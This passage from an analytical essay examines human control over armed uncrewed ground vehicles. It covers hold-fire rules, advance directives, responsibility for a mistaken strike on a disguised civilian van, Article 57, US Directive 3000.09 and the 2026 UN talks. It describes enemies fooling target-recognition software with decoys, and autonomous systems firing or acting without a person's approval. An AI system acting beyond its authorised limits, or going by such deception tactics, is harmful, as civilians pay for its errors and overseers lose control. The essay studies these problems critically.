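| Fire only in defence | Shoot from beside civilians to draw return fire | The enemy gets the first shot |
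| Fire within limits set beforehand | Put decoys or civilians inside the limits and keep real forces outside them | Nobody catches the software's mistakes inside the limits |

A rule to hold fire can still allow the vehicle to attack some targets. The old American rule for lost links let a semi-autonomous weapon attack a target that an operator had already selected. An operator can confirm a tank while the link is good, and the vehicle can fire later when it gets a clear shot. This is safe only if the software has tracked the tank continuously since the operator confirmed it. If the tank disappears behind a building and a similar shape comes out, the vehicle should need a new approval.

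Holding fire can get people killed. Euromaidan Press reports that one Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun held an infantry position alone for a month and a half. If a robot like that stops shooting whenever someone jams it, the enemy can disable part of the defence at will and endanger the soldiers behind it.

Withdrawal works best when a hill has blocked the signal, because the vehicle can follow its own tracks back to the last place where it had contact. If a jammer covers a wide area, the vehicle may have to go a long way. An enemy who has seen this once can mine the route or follow the vehicle to the soldiers controlling it. Withdrawal is a better default for a scout than for a vehicle guarding a bridge, because leaving would expose the bridge.

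US policy is lenient towards some defensive fire. An analyst told Breaking Defense that, under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, some weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles do not need the extra senior review, provided an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. A vehicle that has lost its link has no working supervisor, so the exemption would fit it poorly. Shooting down an incoming drone is still the easiest kind of defensive fire to justify.

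Firing back at people is a harder case. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, retell an American colonel's example from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, move closer and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. A robot that automatically fires at muzzle flashes removes that choice, and an enemy who knows this can deliberately shoot from buildings where civilians may be inside. Self-defence is also a weak justification for the robot, since it has nobody aboard to protect.

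Limits set beforehand might allow a vehicle to attack turreted vehicles east of a river between five and seven in the morning. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a working naval example, the anti-missile gun Goalkeeper, which can fire by itself at fast incoming missiles in open waters, where targets are easy to recognise and falling debris does less harm. They suggest that armies could similarly confine armed robots to open battlefields and ban them from towns.

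Better decoys don't weaken the limits on area and time, which don't depend on what an object looks like, though an enemy who fakes satellite positioning signals might make the vehicle misjudge where it is. The limit on target type is more vulnerable to decoys because it relies on the recognition software they are built to fool. Adding a limit on the number of shots would therefore make sense. A deceived vehicle that may fire only twice before it needs a person's approval can make at most two mistakes, whereas without that limit it could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition.

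By default, a vehicle that may meet civilians should probably hold fire against anything a person hasn't confirmed, while moving to cover or to a place with a signal. Firing within preset limits is easier to justify where civilians have certainly left, although friendly troops who stray into the area would still be at risk.

### Can a vehicle with nobody aboard afford to wait?

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who asked in 2014 whether robots could follow the law as well as soldiers do, gives a reason to think a vehicle can accept the risk of holding fire. Soldiers who are unsure about an approaching figure may shoot because a mistake could get them killed. A robot has no life to protect, so it can risk being hit while it waits until it is surer, and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary. Arkin offers this as a reason to develop autonomous weapons, but it applies at least as well to a vehicle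 that waits for a person's permission.

Suppose an exposed vehicle has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed in each minute it waits. Over three minutes, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. If the vehicle is uncrewed and costs $1 million, the expected loss from waiting is about $143,000. If it carried three soldiers who would die with it, the expected loss would also include about 0.43 lives. An army could reasonably accept the financial loss to avoid shelling a bus, but it would be far harder to ask a crew to accept that risk of death.

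One objection is that commanders may not treat robots as expendable. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are* (2021) discusses the RAND wargame and raises the possibility that the robots are too precious to lose. RAND's own summary, however, reports that the players often used their robots explicitly as bait. But the players lost only game pieces, and a real commander with four robots and no replacements might be more careful.

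Soldiers may also grow attached to a robot. The University of South Australia (2019) describes an experiment in which people working with a personified robot took more personal risks to avoid sacrificing it. If soldiers drive forward to rescue a jammed robot, they expose themselves to the danger that an uncrewed vehicle was meant to spare them. An army can reduce this problem by not giving its robots names or faces.

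The argument also leaves out the people who depend on the robot. A supply vehicle can wait an hour with little harm, but if a robot covering an infantry retreat waits three minutes, it endangers the retreating soldiers, even though they are not inside it.

Deception exposes another weakness, which Sparrow identified in robots that ask for help only when they are unsure. A good decoy makes the software confident, so a vehicle following Arkin's reasoning would not wait. Waiting is less risky with nobody aboard, but this helps against deception only if the vehicle must wait for a person however confident its software is.

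### Decisions made in advance

If a person can't answer during the battle, they may be able to decide beforehand what the vehicle should do. Van Diggelen and colleagues, at the Dutch research institute TNO, define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as safety or privacy. They argue that people must make all such decisions, but a machine may carry out a decision people have already made. They call this *prior control*, and contrast it with *real-time control*, in which a person decides as the problem arises.

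Prior control gives people time to think and to consult a lawyer or an engineer, but they have to decide on older information. Real-time control lets them use current information, if the link works and they have time to look at it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for late changes. One reason came from eight soldiers who tried a simulated search-and-rescue mission with unarmed robots. Several thought human control was important but did not want to achieve it by approving many of the robot's activities.

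How much a machine decides for itself depends on how precisely people have described the target. Van Diggelen and colleagues would not normally say that a guided torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits the ship a crew aimed it at. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound has to interpret more, and an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has to interpret more still. The researchers concede that there is no clear boundary between carrying out a decision and making one.

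Suppose an officer authorises a ground vehicle to destroy tanks in a valley until noon. Villagers have covered a bus with steel plates to protect it from shellfire, and the software classifies it as an armoured vehicle. The vehicle fires at the bus at eleven, inside the valley. It stays within every limit, but nobody decided to attack a bus. Van Diggelen and colleagues also rule out autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. A strict reading of that rule would exclude this vehicle even if it recognised everything correctly, because its classification determines who gets shot, while a loose reading would let it fire at the bus.

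Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, proposes putting such decisions into a document called an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing fast events so that people could follow each decision. The directive would then set out the permitted missions, the limits, who is responsible for what, and which records the vehicle must keep. Devitt offers a method and does not claim that any particular weapon would be justified.

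This preparation could catch some deceptions early. For example, simulating a steel-plated bus might show planners that the software classifies it as an armoured vehicle. But planners can only test the tricks they think of, and an enemy will look for others. The medical comparison is weak here because an illness doesn't adapt to exploit the patient's directive. Patients also accept risks to their own bodies, while the people on the bus haven't agreed to any risk.

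Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further in *Meaningful Human Command* and want to replace the idea of controlling each act. They borrow Devitt's phrase but base it on "mission command", in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They argue that constant supervision cancels the speed that makes autonomy useful and gives the enemy a communications link to attack. Armies already hold commanders responsible for subordinates they can't watch, so the same chain of responsibility could cover machines.

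In one fictional example, an unarmed vehicle evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change of route will add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it continues. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through at first, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander approves once the message arrives.

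This is sensible behaviour for an ambulance, where waiting could kill the patient. An armed vehicle that acted the same way might fire outside its permitted area because its software inferred that the commander would want it to. Hepworth and colleagues recognise that military robots differ from others because they face an intelligent enemy, but they mainly discuss how that enemy disrupts links and command, and their example contains no false target.

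Meaningful human command does no better than prior control in the case of the steel-plated bus. The commander's intent was clear, the vehicle stayed within its limits, and the log records who authorised what. The log helps a later inquiry, but nothing in the arrangement would have stopped the shot, and if the link is still down, the commander can't prevent a second one. Meaningful human command suits driving, scouting and rescue, where a vehicle can usually recover from a mistake. For firing near civilians, it must also require a person to confirm the particular target, a kind of control that Hepworth and colleagues want to move away from.

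### Will a rule to hold fire survive a war?

An army may adopt a cautious default in peacetime and drop it once it starts losing robots. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who opposes autonomous weapons, saw the SESU results as a step in that direction. Smithsonian magazine quoted him warning that partial human oversight "will evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war" and that militaries would go straight to full autonomy if they could.

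The article gives a precedent from Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America. The United States opposed Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, but adopted it against Japan after Pearl Harbor. "We changed our mind," Singer said, because "we were losing". In 1930, the United States had accepted a treaty rule that submarines must bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship.

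The institutions now forming around autonomous weapons may add to the pressure. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on guidance issued two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. The command could write strict rules for lost links as easily as loose ones, but its commanders will want weapons that keep working under jamming.

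Russell did not think the slide was inevitable. He suggested strict legal controls that would ban full autonomy in anti-personnel weapons and allow it only in a few large systems. Lawmakers have shown some interest, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) records one step, although a panel's approval does not make law. Armies have sometimes kept to legal limits even in a desperate war. In Europe during the Second World War, they largely avoided using poison gas on each other's troops, but fear of retaliation probably restrained them as much as the treaty did. That fear would not restrain an army whose enemy had already let its robots fire freely.

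A vehicle's design can make it harder to hastily abandon the rule that a human must approve each target. If a menu setting controls whether the vehicle asks before firing, one frightened officer can change it in seconds. Engineers could instead build a firing circuit that works only with a fresh, signed approval for a particular target, with no setting to bypass it. An army could still rebuild the circuit, but that would take workshop time, leave records and require an order from someone senior.

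Making the rule easier to follow would also help. A relay drone above the trees, still pictures in place of video, and a second operator to take overflow requests would all reduce the number of times a vehicle waits for an answer that doesn't come. Each real target that escapes while a vehicle waits gives commanders another reason to remove the human check, so spending on radio links may do as much to preserve that check as the wording of the policy.

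## Who is responsible for a wrong target, and what do law and policy require?

Suppose enemy fighters want film of an armed robot killing a civilian. They have noticed that the other side's robots stop for anything resembling a gun truck, so they pay a baker to carry a length of steel pipe on the roof of his van, and hide a small heater under the pipe. When the van comes over a rise, one robot's software marks it "armed vehicle, 0.93" and sends the operator a request to fire. The operator approves it in four seconds, and the robot's gun kills the baker.

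A person confirmed this target, as the argument from deception demands, and the confirmation failed. At least four parties contributed to the baker's death.

| Party | What it controlled | What would count most against it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The approval of this shot | Ignoring a clear picture, or a drone that was free to take a closer look |
| Commander | Where the vehicles went and how many alerts each operator had to answer | Orders that left no time for a real check |
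| Developer | The recognition software, the display and the warnings given to the army | Hiding a known weakness |
| Enemy | The disguise | Intending the baker to die |

### What each of them could be charged with

The fighters are the most clearly guilty. Decoys are lawful, but these fighters used a living civilian as bait. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person", even if that other person is innocent. A prosecutor could argue that the fighters murdered the baker through the operator. This would be an unusual use of the rule. The United States, Russia and China have also not joined the court.

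Whether the operator committed a crime depends on what the operator believed. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to *intentionally* direct an attack at civilians, which an operator who honestly mistook the van for a gun truck did not do. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which might cover an operator who approved the attack without looking at the picture. Military discipline can go further and punish carelessness.

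A commander answers for crimes by subordinates that the commander knew of, or should have known of, and failed to prevent or punish. This rule fits a wrong target badly because the vehicle isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime, and if the operator committed none either, there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. The commander is still responsible for their own decisions. If the vehicles under one operator raise 15 alerts a minute, an operator who answers them all has four seconds for each, so whoever set that workload is also responsible for how short the checks are.

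The developer is the hardest party to hold legally responsible. American law protects a military contractor from many lawsuits over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A developer that warned the army about pipes on roofs has therefore shifted much of the responsibility to the army.

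A state can also owe compensation when nobody is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay for violations. States often pay without admitting a violation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to relatives of the people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, but did not admit liability.

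### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues against autonomous weapons because it is hard to find anyone responsible for the deaths they cause. His premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people with a weapon no one will answer for treats their deaths as if they hardly mattered.

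Sparrow then considers three candidates for responsibility. The programmers may have told the army about the system's limits, and they can't predict everything a machine that learns will do. The commander gave the order, but the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice. The machine made the choice, but it can't suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong because no one can properly be held responsible, a problem writers call the *responsibility gap*.

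Sparrow had in mind machines far more independent than the vehicle that shot the baker. Here an operator approved the shot, but if they couldn't have detected the trick in four seconds, their approval doesn't close the responsibility gap, because the person named in the log didn't control the outcome.

Marcus Schulzke replied in 2013, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, that armies already have a way to divide responsibility for agents who act on their own. A private chooses when to shoot, but officers choose the private's training, orders and position, and they answer for those choices. Schulzke would treat an autonomous weapon the same way, dividing responsibility among its makers and the military and civilian leaders above it. Firlej and Taeihagh's distinction between direct and indirect control helps with this division. Direct control is a person's power over what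 the machine does, such as the power to override its decision. Indirect control consists of the design, testing and training that give people grounds to trust the machine. In the baker's case, the operator had a little direct control, while the commander, the developer and the army's testers had nearly all the indirect control.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue instead that the important moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that a death for which nobody is to blame need not make the weapon wrong. People accept this about bridges, which engineers build to a tolerable risk of failure. The comparison is weaker under deception, because engineers can estimate how often a sound bridge will fail, but the enemy decides how often to make a civilian car look like a target.

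A responsibility gap can also arise without robots. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because another agency's officials had misinformed them. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others.

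Schulzke's argument seems stronger for vehicles like those of 2026. A commander could not have foreseen this particular pipe, but any competent commander would foresee that the enemy will try some deception and that four seconds is too short to notice it. There are people to hold responsible, but the legal rules are poorly suited to doing so because they mostly require a single person with a guilty mind.

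### Responsible, or only blameable?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried about the opposite danger, that blame will fall on someone who doesn't deserve it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic, causing the autopilot to disconnect, and pilots used to flying with automation had to take over at once, in the dark, with confusing instruments. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors.

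An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had detected her several seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime, while the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. American accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but they also cited Uber's poor oversight and its failure to guard against complacency in people who watch automation all day. The driver nevertheless bore nearly all of the legal consequences.

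Here, a person is *blameable* if an inquiry can easily attribute the error to them. Being *responsible* takes more, usually enough control to have acted differently and enough information to see why they should have. An approval button makes an operator blameable because the log records their name and the time, but they are responsible only if they could have used the button to prevent the death.

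Accident investigators separate the two with a substitution test. They ask whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the same position. The army could show the baker's van, among real gun trucks, to 20 other operators for four seconds each. If 19 approve it as a target, blaming this operator does not explain the error, and the next operator will make it too. If 15 refuse because they notice bread crates through the windscreen, this operator bears some responsibility.

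The operator is harder to excuse because the vehicle needed permission to fire. If the operator had done nothing, the baker would have lived. Approving without having seen enough is a choice, while failing to veto in time may not be. An operator who knows that four seconds is never enough, but keeps approving for weeks, shares responsibility with the commander who demands such quick approvals. How large that share is depends on whether the army lets operators refuse. If officers punish every escaped gun truck and never ask about hasty approvals, operators have little freedom to withhold approval.

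Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, told UN negotiators that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. In the case of the baker, this principle also protects the operator, because an army can fairly hold operators responsible only if it gives them enough time, a second view and permission to refuse.

### The dignity argument

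Another argument for a human decision is that a machine that kills someone processes that person as an object, which wrongs the victim even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine, which has neither morality nor mortality, should not have the power of life and death over people.

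Suppose the pipe is a real gun and the driver is an enemy soldier on his way to an attack. The software identifies both correctly, there is no deception, and the law permits the shot. The argument from deception gives no reason to object if the vehicle fires by itself, because there was no error for a person to catch. The dignity argument still applies, since no person decided that this man should die. Engineers could answer the argument from deception by building a machine that no decoy can fool, but the dignity argument would still apply to that machine.

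The dignity objection to full autonomy also applies to quick confirmation, because an operator who approves 15 labels a minute spends four seconds on each and has hardly considered anybody's death.

Critics of the dignity objection point out that soldiers have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. An officer who shells a wood doesn't know who is in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If those deaths are also undignified, the objection applies to much of modern war, but if they aren't, it is unclear why using software would make a death undignified. A defender can answer that the officer at least decided to shell that wood at that hour, though a commander who sends an autonomous vehicle into a valley has made a similar kind of decision.

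The more painful objection is that requiring a person's confirmation could kill more civilians. If vehicles firing alone would kill six civilians in a campaign, and vehicles that wait for a person would kill ten because tired operators make more mistakes, the requirement would lead to four more deaths. Those four people would probably rather have lived than have had their dignity respected in this way. Sparrow, who makes a related argument about respect for the enemy in *Robots and respect*, accepts that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on convention. Conventions differ and can change, but violating them can still be wrong, as it is when soldiers mistreat a corpse.

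The dignity argument is therefore a good reason to want human decisions where they lead to few extra deaths, but a weak reason to accept many. Current proposals to ban machines that target people rest mainly on other arguments. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives three practical reasons for its proposed ban: such weapons would be likely to break the law on the battlefield, police forces might adopt them, and armed groups and criminals might get hold of them.

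### Everything feasible

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I comes closest to a legal duty of target confirmation. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

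When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as what is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances of the time, including military ones. The committee on the Kosovo bombing called the duty "high but not absolute". How long a check must take therefore depends on the situation. If the van was 900 metres away, nobody was shooting, and a drone could have filmed it from the side within a minute, a four-second check was not everything feasible. A check that short might have met the duty if the van was driving fast towards soldiers at a checkpoint.

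Lawyers disagree about whether a machine's check can satisfy the duty to verify targets. Those who think it can, including the American military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher in *Out of the Loop* (2013), see sensors and software as tools people use to verify a target. Article 57 does not require a person to see the target. Gunners have fired on radar contacts for decades, and if software recognises tanks better than soldiers do, an army that refuses to use it may break the rule.

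The opposing view starts from the phrase "those who plan or decide", which refers to people. The ICRC has long held that people must make the legal judgements and cannot hand them over to a machine. An officer who switches on a vehicle at six in the morning may not know that a baker will come over the rise at seven, and when the baker appears, no person is verifying whether he is a target.

Article 57's duty to do "everything feasible" supports human confirmation where it works, but does not require it for every target. If a human check is feasible and would catch errors that the software misses, an army that leaves it out has not met this duty, however good the software is. Nor has an army that relies on a soldier's glance when a program could have compared the van with last week's pictures of the village. But an operator who approves 95 per cent of whatever appears on the screen hardly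 improves on the software, so that operator's approval should not count for much as verification.

The duty to suspend an attack creates a separate problem for machines. If a child had climbed out of the van in the fifth second, a person or a machine would have had to notice and hold the next burst. A vehicle that is built to detect only guns and turrets might not notice the child.

### American policy

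The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its military manual requires feasible precautions. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, battlefields and functions of the same weapon. The judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so the Directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and the four-second approval could comply with it.

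Its rules on testing bear more directly on deception. Weapons must work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which should include pipes on roofs. A weapon that can't keep an engagement within its commander's and operator's intentions must end the engagement or request more input from the operator. That safeguard would not have saved the baker, because the vehicle did request input and the software detected no sign that anything was wrong. The display must also be easy for trained operators to understand.

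The vehicle in this case would not need the extra review by senior officials if it had no mode for firing without approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need, and the department must then notify Congress.

The update the president ordered in June was still overdue in early December. The department must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change.

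Congress may write some of the policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. As Arms Control Association reports, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It is more specific than the Directive about the means:

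- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, and to intervene or stop it.
- A fail-safe must let them take manual control.
- The weapon must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The department must keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

None of this requires approval of each target. The records would still matter a great deal to an inquiry into the baker's death, because they could show whether four seconds was one operator's lapse or the whole unit's habit. The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies. The department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

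The provisions were not known to have become law by early December. Defence bills usually pass at the end of the year, and negotiators often drop sections at that stage.

The Pentagon is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth, the defense secretary, proposed on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November called its mission officially approved. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should start work by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation. The memo describes the mission as fielding cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in quantity,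 and winning "the cost exchange". That description doesn't mention human judgement, which may only mean that the subject was left to the Directive.

### The UN talks of 2026

International talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement on these systems.

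For most of that time the central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved the phrase from the part that restated existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. The move implied a new obligation, which several governments did not want.

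The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a last round of cuts. By then the phrase had become "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but could accept the new. In another United Nations transcript, from the final day, Turkey said that the words set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

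In closed UN talks, the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected, The Washington Post reported, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). This cut matters most here because the requirement was, in effect, target confirmation. A Ukrainian digest of the Post's story adds that American and Russian officials proposed changes for about 15 hours, and that the demand for systems to work "predictably" and "reliably" was also removed. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the talks. A week later, Austria's delegate made a similar complaint in public, saying that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute at the request of a few delegations.

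The report does contain an agreed description of the weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes it as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by an operator. The chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A vehicle whose gun can fire without approval would therefore probably count even when its settings require approval.

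Sari sees a difficulty in applying the description to networked forces, where one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may validate it, and a third machine may fire, in a combination that changes from hour to hour. Read literally, the description could cover an unarmed scout robot simply because its data may be used in an attack. States might then have to give that robot the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, and Sari finds it unclear whether they intended this.

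Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report weaker than the discussions behind it but good enough to start treaty negotiations. In November, the parties' review conference in Geneva declined to start them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says that at about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by 3:30 a.m. the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

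The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states in favour of binding rules or open to negotiating them. Those states could draft a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

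### What the major powers say they will do

At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that existing law is sufficient and that it sees no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also called human control important for obeying the law, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. A state could then count a four-second approval or a general order given the day before as human control.

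Britain's policy, published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In September 2026 the British delegate welcomed the experts' report and wanted the work to continue within the CCW, but did not call for a binding treaty.

China has supported banning only a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it called them unacceptable if they meet all of five conditions, which are that they are lethal, operate with no human control from start to finish, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can evolve beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all these features. A ground vehicle that could be switched off would fall outside the ban even if it chose every target itself. In September, China welcomed the report and asked for a next step that everyone could accept.

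| Rule or policy | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Everything feasible to verify the target | Binding on its parties |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of human judgment | In force, update overdue |
| US Senate committee draft | The same, with means to intervene and records of targeting | Not known to be law |
| UN experts' report | Control and human judgment | Not binding |
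| British policy | Context-appropriate human involvement | National policy |
| Chinese position | A ban on uncontrollable, indiscriminate weapons | Proposal |
| Russian position | Human control in a form each state chooses | National policy |

None of these expressly requires a person to confirm each target. If the baker's family asked a court whether four seconds was enough, it would have to rely mainly on Article 57, which was written in 1977 for human attackers.
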